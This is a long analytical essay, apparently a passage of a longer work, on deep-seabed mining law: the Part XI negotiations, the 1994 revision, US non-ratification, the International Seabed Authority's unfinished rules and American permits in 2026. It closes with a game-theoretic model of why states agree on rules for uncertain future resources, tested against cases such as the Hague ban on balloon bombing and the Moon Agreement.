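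Fifteen years after commercial mining began anywhere in the Area, a conference would have reviewed the whole system. If the conference had not reached agreement within five years, three-quarters of the member states could have adopted changes. Those changes would have bound every member once three-quarters had ratified them. The Japanese company would have kept its rights under its existing contract, but its next contract would have come under the new rules, even if Japan had rejected them.

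Member states were to lend the Enterprise half the money for its first mine, interest-free, and guarantee its loans for the rest, in proportion to their contributions to the UN. The United States paid a quarter of the UN budget, so it would have been the largest backer of a company that competed with American firms.

### The MIT model

The financial terms were especially hard to negotiate because few delegates knew what a mine would cost or earn. James Sebenius, who served in the American delegation, recounts in his 1984 book *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* how a computer model helped them. J. D. Nyhart's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built the model with money from the US Commerce Department. It simulated a mining project from exploration to the sale of metals. In its main case, a project costing about $560 million earned a return of roughly 18% a year.

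India had proposed that companies pay $60 million for each site before they started mining. The United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed that the Indian fee could make a mine unprofitable because the company would pay it about five years before selling any metal. It also showed that a mine could afford some early payment, which undermined the American position.

A simplified calculation shows why the timing of payments matters. A company that needs a 15% return loses as much by paying $60 million now as by paying $121 million in five years (60 × 1.15⁵ = 120.7). If the Authority could borrow at 8%, $60 million now would be worth the same to it as $88 million in five years (60 × 1.08⁵ = 88.2). Both would therefore be better off if the company paid $100 million in five years, when sales began, instead of $60 million at the start. The Authority would bear some risk, because a project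 that failed before then would pay nothing.

Developing countries had reason to distrust the model because of who had paid for it, and mining companies disliked its finding that they could afford to pay more. But its results were awkward for both sides, which helped it gain acceptance. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the financial talks, used them to work out a compromise under which companies would pay little in the early years and more if a mine did well. The Authority later received a new model from MIT (2022), based on the same principle that "Dollars in early years are not equal to dollars in later years".

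The model still depended on guesses about costs and metal prices in an industry that did not exist. According to a United Nations record of the conference, the committee drafting the mining rules was relying on assumptions "which might prove to be wrong". Negotiators also could not use any model to decide who should control the Authority.

### Reagan's refusal and the rival system

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations had negotiated most of these terms. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, ordered a review and replaced the leading American negotiators. In January 1982 he said that the United States would return to the talks but that Part XI needed major changes. The conference made some, including protection for companies and states that had already invested in exploration, but they did not satisfy him.

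On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. On 9 July Reagan announced that he would not sign, although he considered most of the Convention's other provisions acceptable. He gave these objections to Part XI:

- It would deter companies from developing seabed minerals, although such development should benefit every country.
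- It did not give the United States a role in decisions that fairly reflected and protected its interests.
- Amendments could take effect for the United States without its approval.
- It required companies to transfer private technology.
- National liberation movements might share in the revenue.
- It did not assure future miners of access to the minerals.

Congress had already provided an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of June 1980, which let an American agency license companies to explore for nodules but allowed no commercial mining before 1988. One of its committees had held hearings on licensing seabed miners in 1975 and 1976, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deep Seabed Mining* (1976). The act claimed no sovereignty over the seabed, and Congress described it as temporary until a treaty took effect. It also set up a revenue-sharing fund, financed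 by a tax that worked out at 0.75% of the value of the metals.

West Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union passed their own seabed mining laws. In September 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on a way to settle overlapping claims by their companies. In 1984 eight industrial states promised not to license mining on sites that another had already licensed. The United States issued exploration licences to four consortia that year.

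Developing countries called this system illegal. They argued that nobody could take exclusive possession of the common heritage, and that the 1970 declaration, which no state had opposed, had ruled out mining outside an international regime. They also regarded the Convention as a package in which industrial states had gained navigation rights through straits, and coastal states had gained economic zones, in exchange for accepting Part XI. In March 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States and said that his government would follow the navigation rules as existing customary law. The Group of 77 saw this as taking the benefits of the package without accepting Part XI. In 1985 the commission preparing for the Authority declared that it would not recognise claims made outside the Convention.

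The Americans replied that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, and that mining was one of the freedoms of the high seas. They were right about the treaty, but freedom of the seas was a poor legal basis for mining. It might let an American company collect nodules, but it would not stop companies from countries outside the arrangement taking them from the same site. Banks were unlikely to lend hundreds of millions of dollars on those terms. Developing countries had a more credible legal claim to the seabed but could not mine it, so neither side had a workable system.

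### What had changed by 1994

In July 1990, according to the United Nations' *The Agreement*, the UN Secretary-General began informal talks about the objections to Part XI, most of them from industrialised countries. By then demand for metals had grown more slowly than forecasters expected in the 1970s, mines on land had met it, and prices were too low to justify mining five kilometres down. This left rich countries without an urgent need for the nodules and poor countries unable to count on the revenue.

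The end of the Cold War also weakened support for a large international state enterprise. The Soviet bloc had collapsed, and many developing countries were selling off state companies under pressure from debt. The preamble to the agreement that came out of the talks refers to economic changes, "including market-oriented approaches".

In November 1993 Guyana became the sixtieth state to ratify the Convention, which would therefore take effect a year later. Nearly all of the sixty were developing countries, with Iceland the main exception. They might have to pay for the Authority without the richest states, which would have no vote on the treaty's rules when it took effect.

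On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, including Russia's, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). The negotiators called it an agreement on "implementation", but it cancelled many of Part XI's provisions. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) prevails where it conflicts with Part XI. Any state that joins the Convention now automatically accepts the revision. States that had already ratified could sign under a simplified procedure and would be bound a year later unless they objected. The negotiators thus avoided the Convention's slow amendment procedure.

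| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the Enterprise | Members fund its first mine through loans and guarantees | Members owe it nothing, and it must begin with joint ventures | Funding dropped, role reduced |
| Technology | Companies must sell it if the open market cannot supply it | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures, and governments promise to cooperate | Compulsion dropped |
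| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, but world trade rules limit subsidies | Dropped |
| Payments by miners | Detailed rates, and $1 million a year before mining | The Authority sets rates later, similar to those on land | Softened |
| Review conference | Three-quarters of members can impose changes after five years | No such conference | Dropped |
| Most important Council votes | Two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on the subject | Two-thirds, unless a majority in any one chamber objects | Four groups gain a veto |
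| Rejecting a plan that the commission supports | Consensus, leaving out the sponsor | Two-thirds, with a majority in every chamber | Slightly easier |

The chambers shifted power the most. Large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters from land each have a chamber of four states. The fourth chamber consists of the developing countries elected for their special interests or to represent regions. Three large investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 Council members support. Two can save a mining plan that the commission has endorsed, because a tie in their chamber is not a majority against it. If the United States joins, it will also get a seat among the consumers, because the text reserves one for the country with the largest economy in 1994.

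The revision did not fully resolve Reagan's objection to amendments. An amendment to the mining rules can still bind every member once three-quarters have ratified it. But the Council must first approve it by consensus, so the United States could use its seat to block any amendment it disliked.

Developing countries kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and the Authority. They also won a promise of help for countries whose exports suffered from seabed mining. The United Nations' *Forty-eighth Session, 100th Meeting* (1994) records that Mexico, the third state to ratify the original Convention, told the Assembly it was satisfied, and that the Australian delegate, Richard Butler, described the moment as one in which a generation could say "it is good, it is done".

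### The Senate

Most industrial states joined within a few years, but the United States did not. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it with the Convention that October to the Senate, where two-thirds of senators must consent to a treaty. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, opposed the Convention and held no hearings on it. The United States took part in the Authority as a provisional member until November 1998, when that status expired.

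The committee endorsed the Convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 Republican senators said they opposed it, which was exactly enough to defeat it. Supporters have included George W. Bush, the navy's leaders and much of American business. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that the revision had made the seabed terms acceptable, but Edwin Meese, Reagan's attorney general, remained opposed.

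Opponents object to giving an international body authority over American companies and to sharing revenue from oil on the outer continental shelf, which a different part of the Convention requires. Groves (2012), in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, argued that domestic law and agreements with other countries were enough. He said joining would expose companies to "the whims of an unelected and unaccountable" organisation. His argument takes little account of the veto the United States would have on the Council. But supporters have struggled to show what the United States loses by staying out. The American navy already uses the navigation rules, and for decades no American company was ready to mine.

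### Unfair, premature or mispriced

It was fair to make companies pay for nodules. Governments charge for minerals on land, and Nixon had proposed sharing seabed revenue with poor countries. In return, a company would have received exclusive rights to a site that other members had to respect, which no single government could offer. Reagan had a better case against the Enterprise, which would have competed with private miners using cheap public money and technology that those miners had to sell. It could also have gone up to ten years without paying the Authority anything. He also had good reason to reject amendments that the Senate had not approved.

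Mispricing was a smaller problem. The MIT model had given the negotiators a sensible way to set the payments, and they could have adjusted the rates again. Reagan's main complaints were about control and access, and a lower royalty would not have stopped other members from outvoting the United States.

The detailed terms were clearly premature. The negotiators wrote tonnages of nickel into the treaty, but by 1994 the seabed mining industry had not sold any nickel. Pardo had warned against including detailed mining terms in March 1970, in a statement that Elisabeth Mann Borgese quotes in her introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975). He thought they might prove wrong and would be slow to change, so he wanted the treaty to set up a balanced body with the power to make the rules later.

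According to Borgese, mostly a small group of rich countries wanted a detailed mining code in the treaty, while the majority preferred general principles. The rich countries had good reason to want the details fixed, since they expected to be outvoted in the Authority. In 1994 they accepted a text that left most of the details for later, probably because they now had enough votes to block rules they disliked. Without similar protection in 1982, it would have been hard to persuade them to accept Pardo's more flexible approach.

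Starting early did have one advantage because, as in Antarctica, nobody had a mine to lose when governments rewrote the terms. But the 1994 negotiators left the rules for commercial mining unwritten. They added a clause that lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract require the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application, possibly without finished rules. Nauru invoked this clause in 2021.

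## The International Seabed Authority: unfinished mining rules and American permits

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, invoked the two-year clause for a company it sponsors, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). NORI belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect nodules from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. By 2026 NORI still held an exploration contract from the International Seabed Authority, but The Metals Company had also asked the US government, through its American subsidiary TMC USA, for permission to mine in the same zone.

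### Contractors and their sponsors

The Authority is based in Kingston, Jamaica, and has 172 members, including the European Union. So far it has allowed only exploration. It has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A contractor, which may be a private company or a government agency, gets the exclusive right to survey a site for 15 years. In return it must report every year, study the local environment and train people from developing countries.

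Every contractor needs a sponsoring state. In 2010 Nauru, worried that it could not pay for a serious accident, prompted the Authority to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what a sponsor is responsible for. The Chamber answered in 2011 that a sponsor must pass adequate laws and enforce them. A sponsor that has done so does not have to pay for damage its contractor causes. This is a lighter duty than the one in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, and it can leave damage uncompensated when the contractor is a small subsidiary that cannot pay. Members of the Authority have discussed requiring parent companies to accept liability but have not agreed.

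The Convention requires a second sponsor if another member state or its nationals have "effective control" of the applicant, but it does not define the term. NORI is a Nauruan company with a Canadian parent. Depending on the definition, Canada might have to sponsor it too, and companies from rich countries might lose access to sites reserved for poor countries.

### What happened when the deadline passed

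Nauru gave notice in June 2021, which gave the Authority's Council until 9 July 2023 to complete the mining rules. The Council missed the deadline. A company still had to apply before it could mine, and the Council would then have had to "consider and provisionally approve" its plan on the basis of the Convention and whatever rules existed. Some governments thought these words obliged the Council to approve, while others argued that a duty to consider a plan must include the right to refuse it.

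In July 2023 the Council declared that nobody should mine before the rules were ready, and it aimed to finish them in 2025. It did not decide what it would do if an application arrived first. No application arrived. The Metals Company had planned to apply in June 2025, but announced that March that it would apply to the United States instead. The Council also missed its 2025 target.

The clause remains available, and the voting rules strengthen it. The Council needs consensus to adopt the mining rules, so a single member can hold them up. But under the 1994 voting rules, even 20 of the 36 members could not reject a mining plan that the technical commission has endorsed. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Governments that block the rules to prevent mining could therefore have to judge an application without detailed rules.

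### The draft rules in 2026

Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental diplomacy, describes the Council's two meetings in 2026 in *1st Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) and *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). In March, delegates took environmental management and monitoring off their list of outstanding issues, but they were arguing about parts of that subject again in July. The main subjects stood as follows by the end of July.

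| Subject | Broadly agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Regional environmental plans | The Authority should consider a mining application only if it has adopted a plan for that region and type of mineral | Whether an application can go ahead while the plan is under review |
| Monitoring | Companies should track the cumulative effects of mining | Whether independent experts should monitor the site too |
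| Effective control | The test should look at the facts of who runs a company | The wording, and what it means for sponsorship |
| Monopolies | A general clause against them, with details elsewhere | How to measure concentration |
| Whistle-blowers | One policy for the whole Authority | Who handles complaints |
| Payments | A standard for reviewing the rates | How to price environmental damage and share the revenue |
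| Minerals covered | Nothing yet | Nodules only, or also the metal-rich crusts on undersea mountains and deposits around hot vents |

The negotiators have moved many details into separate standards that the Authority can revise later, roughly as Pardo recommended in 1970. But they have written only a few of these. The most important would set limits on harm such as noise, toxicity and clouds of sediment, and Brazil pointed out that scientists lack the data to define some of these limits.

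Compensating countries that have mines on land has also become a problem. A consultants' study that the conservation group Oceans North cited in July estimates that they could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn. If that is right, the Authority could not give them the help promised in 1994 and still have money to share among its members. The estimate assumes a large industry, which may never exist. The Council also failed again to agree on how to elect the commission that is supposed to handle compensation.

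### Forty-six states for a pause

By the end of the July session, 46 countries, more than a quarter of the Authority's members, supported a ban, a moratorium or a "precautionary pause" on seabed mining. They include France, Germany, Brazil and Britain. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo joined during the meeting. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, argued that it is wise to be patient when the consequences may be irreversible.

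Nauru (listed as Naoero in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin) replied that the treaty does not provide for such a pause and that precaution does not justify an indefinite ban. China, Japan and Russia also want the rules finished. China said that agreeing on the rules was the most effective response to countries acting alone.

Both sides can cite the Convention. It plainly expects mining to happen, but it also requires effective protection of the marine environment, and supporters of a pause say that nobody yet knows how to provide it. They have little prospect of getting a formal moratorium, but they can withhold their consent to the rules, which carries the risk described above.

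### The contract for The Metals Company's subsidiary

NORI's exploration contract was due to end in July 2026. Its application for an extension was awkward because the Authority was already asking whether contractors had broken their obligations by helping with plans to mine outside its system. In January the Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, had written to ask all 21 contractors about possible breaches. None reported a breach, and two called the request unlawful.

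At the end of May, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, another subsidiary of The Metals Company, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to clarify or provide information about the procedure behind the inquiry, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. It has not yet decided the case itself.

The Council nevertheless extended NORI's contract, along with one German and one Chinese contract, on its technical commission's recommendation. France, Germany and others insisted that the extension would not affect the outcome of the inquiry. Greenpeace objected that NORI's survey data had gone into the American application, and warned that companies would take a lack of consequences as permission. The objection is serious, but refusing the extension before the inquiry finished would have been hard to defend in court, and the Authority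 would have lost its most direct legal hold on the company.

### The American route

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which told officials to speed up seabed mining permits in American waters and beyond. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles permits for the Area under the 1980 seabed mining act. A NOAA rule of January 2026 lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together, instead of exploring under a licence first.

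TMC USA submitted a combined application of this kind in March 2026. NOAA gave notice in August 2026 that the application contained all the required information, and held an online hearing on 13 October. The Metals Company had expected the process, which includes an environmental impact statement, to finish by the end of March 2027, according to Mining Connection. In November it said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Its shares rose 13% that morning.

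By early December NOAA had not announced a permit. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* lists no commercial permits as of July. It lists only two exploration licences, which NOAA issued in 1984 and Lockheed Martin now holds.

Other companies are following. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *permit applications and consultation requests deep seabed hard minerals mining* (2026) shows five pending applications from four companies. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that the areas companies are seeking under American law in the Pacific now rival the Authority's licences in size. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reports that the government also auctioned leases near American Samoa in November, and that one company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19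 cents an acre. That seabed belongs to the United States, so the auction does not raise the same legal question.

American courts may slow the permitting. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying one of TMC USA's exploration applications. Their case concerns American procedure rather than international law. They allege that the agency withheld documents that the 1980 act required it to publish (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

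### Does the common heritage rule bind the United States?

The American delegation attended the Authority's Assembly in July as an observer. It repeated its government's argument from the 1980s that the seabed regime is a contract among its members and leaves the United States free to mine. The American government accepts that it must respect other states' use of the same freedom.

Opponents reply that a treaty rule can become customary law, which binds every state. For that to happen, states must generally follow the rule and believe that the law requires them to. Nearly all governments have accepted the Convention, and nobody has mined the Area commercially without the Authority's consent. The United States voted for the 1970 declaration of principles and signed the 1994 agreement. A state that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratification.

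These arguments make a good case that no state may own the deep seabed, and the American act itself disclaims sovereignty. It is much harder to show that custom obliges a non-member to apply to the Authority and pay it royalties. The United States has objected to those arrangements since 1982, and a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it. The signature is also weak evidence after more than thirty years. The remaining question is whether an exclusive licence to remove nodules amounts to appropriating the seabed, which is much like the question of who owns ice mined on the Moon.

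Carvalho has called unilateral mining a violation of international law. In July, though, she proposed that the Assembly ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on whether the rule against appropriation had become customary international law. Members could not agree on whether to request one or what it should address. Antigua and Barbuda warned that too narrow an opinion could undermine the Authority. Malta will collect proposals for the 2027 session. An advisory opinion would not bind the United States.

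The Convention forbids the Authority's members to recognise rights to seabed minerals that a company acquires outside its rules, and The Metals Company depends on several of those members. It is incorporated in Canada, and its offshore partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland. If Canada, Switzerland or the countries that might process the nodules enforced the ban, an American permit would be worth much less. The American delegation complained in July about measures that block companies operating under national systems, which suggests that it recognises this risk.

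### What test mining did to the seabed

The longest record from a mining test in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone began in 1979, when a consortium drove a prototype collector across the seabed. Daniel Jones and colleagues surveyed the site in 2023 and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the tracks were still clearly visible. Some small and mobile animals had come back, but few of the larger ones that live fixed in place had. The team found little lasting effect on animals in the surrounding area, where stirred-up sediment had settled.

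German scientists ran a different experiment off Peru in 1989, dragging a plough over about 11 square kilometres of seabed. Tobias Vonnahme and colleagues found in 2020 that microbes in the tracks had not recovered after 26 years, and estimated that the microbes' role in the ecosystem would take more than fifty years to return to normal. The plough buried the nodules, whereas mining would remove them. Nodules grow only a few millimetres in a million years, so animals that need a hard surface would permanently lose their habitat.

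The most realistic test was NORI's own in 2022, when its collector lifted about 3,000 tonnes of nodules to a ship. Eva Stewart and colleagues, whose research The Metals Company funded, compared samples taken before the test and two months after it. They found 37% fewer small sediment-dwelling animals and 32% fewer species in the collector's tracks. Where only the sediment cloud had reached, the number of animals did not fall, but the balance between species changed.

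Hardly anyone now disputes that a collector does severe, long-lasting damage where it drives, but people still disagree about how far the damage would spread. The tests probably understate the harm, because animals could recolonise these test tracks from untouched seabed close by, whereas a commercial mine might clear hundreds of square kilometres a year for decades. The tests also don't show whether a seabed mine would be worse than the alternative, which for nickel is often a mine in an Indonesian rainforest.

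### Does anyone need the metal?

Mining companies used to argue mainly that electric cars would need far more nickel and cobalt than mines on land could supply. But by 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, nearly half the electric-car batteries sold worldwide, by capacity, contained neither metal. Indonesia also expanded its nickel production so fast that the price roughly halved between early 2023 and 2025. The forecasts of the 1970s had failed in a similar way.

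The United States now puts more weight on security in its case for seabed mining, because China dominates the refining of several of these metals. A government may reasonably want its own source of cobalt even when the world has plenty. That is a reason to subsidise a mine, but it does not show that the mine would make a profit or produce revenue to share.

### What the Authority can and cannot stop

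Creating the Authority decades before the industry has had some benefits. Exploration contracts have paid for much of what scientists know about the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and the Authority keeps contractors' environmental data in a public database. Small states such as Palau and Vanuatu have a forum to debate an industry that would operate in their ocean. No company has mined the Area commercially, although high costs and technical problems are much of the reason. The chair of the technical commission reported in July that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than planned, and that they blamed the lack of mining rules.

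The same delay helped push The Metals Company to seek American permits. One observer group told the Assembly that many of the challenges to the Authority came from its failure to finish the rules. Finishing them sooner might have kept the company within the Authority's system, but the American option, which has existed since 1980, would have remained.

The pending applications in the United States overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed that the Authority has reserved for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and for developing countries. The Enterprise can do little about this, because it has only an interim director-general and a budget of $794,500 for the next two years. The Authority's members, meanwhile, elected Italy to the Council in July on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined.

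## Why early agreement was possible: uncertain stakes and other explanations

An early start is not enough to explain agreement. Both superpowers joined the regimes for Antarctica, outer space and atomic energy, but the United States refused to join the seabed regime, even though negotiations began decades before anyone could mine the seabed.

In discussing the Antarctic minerals talks, Arthur Watts argued that states should negotiate while none of them can tell who will gain. His argument appeals to anyone who wants early rules, because it implies that agreement gets harder as states learn what they stand to gain. The historical record only partly supports it.

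### Two kinds of veil

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed the argument in the 1980s with national constitutions in mind. They asked how people with conflicting interests could agree unanimously on how to run a country, and answered that people can agree on rules more easily than on single decisions. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price of milk, knowing what it would cost the farm. The same farmer might accept a rule against government interference in any price, because its overall effect on the farm is much harder to work out.

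The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for people to predict how it will affect them. People who can't predict this try above all to avoid disaster. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a rule under which one citizen, chosen by lot, decides who goes to prison and for how long. Almost everyone would vote against it, even though everyone would have the same chance of being chosen.

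The philosopher John Rawls had used a similar image, the veil of ignorance, in 1971. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, a position no real person has ever been in. Buchanan's veil describes uncertainty that real people face. The economics website Econlib gives the example of liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but not whether they will cause the next accident or suffer from it, so they can agree on a fair rule out of self-interest. Similarly, a diplomat behind the veil of uncertainty knows which country to represent, but not how the treaty will affect that country in thirty years.

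Oran Young, an American political scientist, brought the idea into the study of treaties in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989). In Young's model of "institutional bargaining", states look for consensus without knowing the full range of possible results. Since they can't calculate what each would get, they have more reason to look for terms that benefit everyone and less reason to fight over shares. Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes this veil from Rawls's in much the same way as Econlib does.

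Citizens have to live under some set of rules, so they can't avoid the choice of a constitution, but a government can usually stay out of a treaty or wait until it knows more.

### A model with two states

Suppose two states can either race for something worth V to the winner, at a cost of c each, or agree to split it equally. A state with a chance p of winning expects pV − c from the race and V/2 from the agreement. It signs only if

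pV − c ≤ V/2, which means p ≤ 1/2 + c/V.

If the prize is worth V = 100 and the race costs c = 20, the limit is 0.7. A state with a 60% chance of winning expects 40 from the race and 50 from the agreement, so it signs. If the prize is worth 1,000 and the race still costs 20, the limit falls to 0.52. The same state, with the same odds, now expects 580 from the race and 500 from the agreement, so it refuses.

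States agree more easily when they don't know who would win a race. A state that rates its chances as even will sign whatever the size of the prize, because an agreement gives it half and racing would give it the same half on average, minus the cost of the race. If a new technology is about to give one of the two states a 90% chance of winning, but neither knows which, both will sign today. Once they find out, the favoured state will refuse even when the prize is only 100.

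Doubt about the size of the prize can either allow an agreement or prevent one. If the prize has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth 1,000, the average is 190 and the limit is about 0.605, so the state with a 60% chance of winning just about signs. If the two values are equally likely, the average is 550 and the limit is about 0.54, so the state refuses. The hope of a very large prize can therefore prevent an agreement that the state would have signed if it had accurately estimated the prize to be modest.

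So far the cost of the race has been fixed, but rivals usually spend more when the prize is larger. If each spends a fifth of the prize, the limit is 0.7 whatever the prize's size, so a discovery no longer ends the agreement. If each spends half the prize, even a state that is certain to win does no better by racing.

| Prize (V) | Cost to each state (c) | Highest chance of winning at which a state signs |
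|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.00 |

The model leaves out a good deal. Governments may overrate their chances. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning 100 at a cost of 20, both will refuse to share the prize, although they can't both be right. They can also divide the prize unequally. A state with a 60% chance of winning 1,000 would accept 580. That leaves 420 for its rival, which expects only 380 from racing. In principle, some division is always better for both sides than racing, but they still have to agree on one and trust each other to respect it.

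### The ban on bombing from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop bombs from balloons for five years. The balloons of the time were very inaccurate, but delegates expected better, steerable ones soon, so they made the ban temporary. France, Germany, Italy and Russia were among the states that ratified it.

By the second Hague conference in 1907, aeroplanes had flown and several armies were developing airships. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the ban. In 1910 the lawyer Arthur Kuhn attributed their opposition mainly to the "relative advance" each had made in aeronautics. In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane.

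These reversals look like the effect of declining uncertainty, but Britain moved the other way. It refused the ban in 1899, when the future of air warfare was most uncertain. Lord Wolseley, a senior British soldier, wanted the army to explore bombing from balloons because better weapons could make up for a shortage of men. In 1907 Britain supported renewing the ban because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Better knowledge of the future thus turned three countries against the ban and one in favour of it. That fits the theory, since a state that expects to lose a race has good reason to prefer a rule. Britain's refusal in 1899 fits badly, because uncertainty should have made it easier to agree. The episode also can't show whether uncertainty or low military value made the early agreement possible, because bombing from balloons was both unpredictable and nearly useless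 in 1899.

States have also banned weapons when it was clear who would lose from the ban. In the 1890s Britain began making expanding "dum-dum" bullets for its colonial wars. Other delegations at The Hague supported a ban in 1899 partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. Britain objected, but accepted the rule by 1907 because using the bullets was damaging its reputation. Early rules can be useful even if they don't cover later weapons. An 1868 ban on explosive bullets strengthened the case against expanding ones because Britain had already accepted the principle behind it.

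Too much uncertainty can stall negotiations. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. The Red Cross tried to convey the danger by comparing them with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, and officials who had been indifferent began to take the subject seriously. Governments adopted a ban that October. They also saw little military use for the weapons, and the Pentagon had cancelled its own programme. Agreement came just as the weapons were becoming available, which is later than the theory would suggest.

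### The Moon Agreement

Nobody was close to mining the Moon in 1979, so the theory of the veil predicts an easy agreement. The negotiators agreed on a text, but no major space power joined.

Raclin (1986), in *From Ice to Ether*, traces the negotiations back to an Argentine draft of 1970. A 1972 United States draft described the Moon's natural resources as "the common heritage of all mankind", and the final text uses almost the same words. In Article 11 the parties promise to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining is "about to become feasible". The regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped to explore the Moon.

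By 1979 the phrase "common heritage" had become a problem in Washington. The American government had understood it to mean that everyone would have access. Developing countries understood it to rule out private ownership and to require shared control and benefits, as in the seabed talks then under way. American companies assumed that the Moon would get a similar regime. Marne Dubs of the American Mining Congress, an industry group, told a Senate hearing in 1980 that the phrase now meant transferring wealth, technology and political control to developing countries. The American Bar Association's natural resources section and the aerospace industry's association were also opposed.

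The model helps to explain this failure. Uncertainty about a resource's value does not make a strong state sign when there is little doubt about who is likely to get it. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, told the same hearing that no insurmountable technical obstacle prevented the use of lunar minerals, but nobody knew whether using them would ever be profitable. There was much less doubt about who would reach them first, because only the United States and the Soviet Union had brought anything back from the Moon.

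The space powers also had little to save by signing. Neither was paying for a race to mine the Moon, and the 1967 treaty already ruled out territorial claims. With c close to zero, the model's limit is close to one half, so any state that thinks it is slightly ahead will stay out.

The vagueness of Article 11 did not make agreement easier either. Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning suggests that states should find it easier to accept a general rule when they can't calculate its effects, but American companies expected the future mining regime to take the form they most disliked.

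### Low value, few players and fear

The simplest alternative to uncertain stakes as an explanation is that governments give up things they don't much want. Morton Royse wrote in a 1928 book on aerial bombing that the more effective a weapon is, the less governments tend to restrict it. Antarctica, orbital bombs and the seabed all fit this explanation. Most industrial states joined the seabed regime only after the expected profits had faded.

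Low value and uncertainty are hard to separate as explanations, because distant gains are usually both uncertain and low in value. Rabitz attributes the relatively easy talks on Antarctic minerals to uncertainty about the gains, and the bitter seabed talks to the belief that mining was imminent. But Rabitz also points out that there were no tangible commercial interests in Antarctica, which could explain the difference equally well. Atomic energy is the main exception to the low-value explanation, because governments in the 1950s badly wanted nuclear power and still created the IAEA.

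Agreement is also easier when few states are capable of the activity being regulated, but only if those states control the terms. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle most of the Outer Space Treaty between themselves. In the seabed talks, too, only a handful of countries had companies that could hope to mine, but they were negotiating with well over a hundred others that could outvote them.

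Fear corresponds to a high c in the model, because a race that might end in nuclear war is very bad even for the winner. Young's 1989 article includes outside shocks, such as Chernobyl and the damage to the ozone layer, among the things that help negotiators succeed. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a rule before the disaster, but negotiators have drawn on shocks from related events. The founders of the IAEA had Hiroshima in mind, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the campaign against blinding lasers used the memory of poison gas.

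### Leaders and package deals

Young's 1991 article distinguishes three kinds of individual leadership in negotiations. Structural leaders use the power of the state they represent, intellectual leaders supply ideas, and entrepreneurial leaders put together deals that others can accept. Eisenhower and his diplomats provided structural leadership on Antarctica, while Julio Escudero's proposal to freeze the claims was an intellectual contribution. Tommy Koh acted as an entrepreneurial leader when he used the MIT model to broker the agreement on seabed payments.

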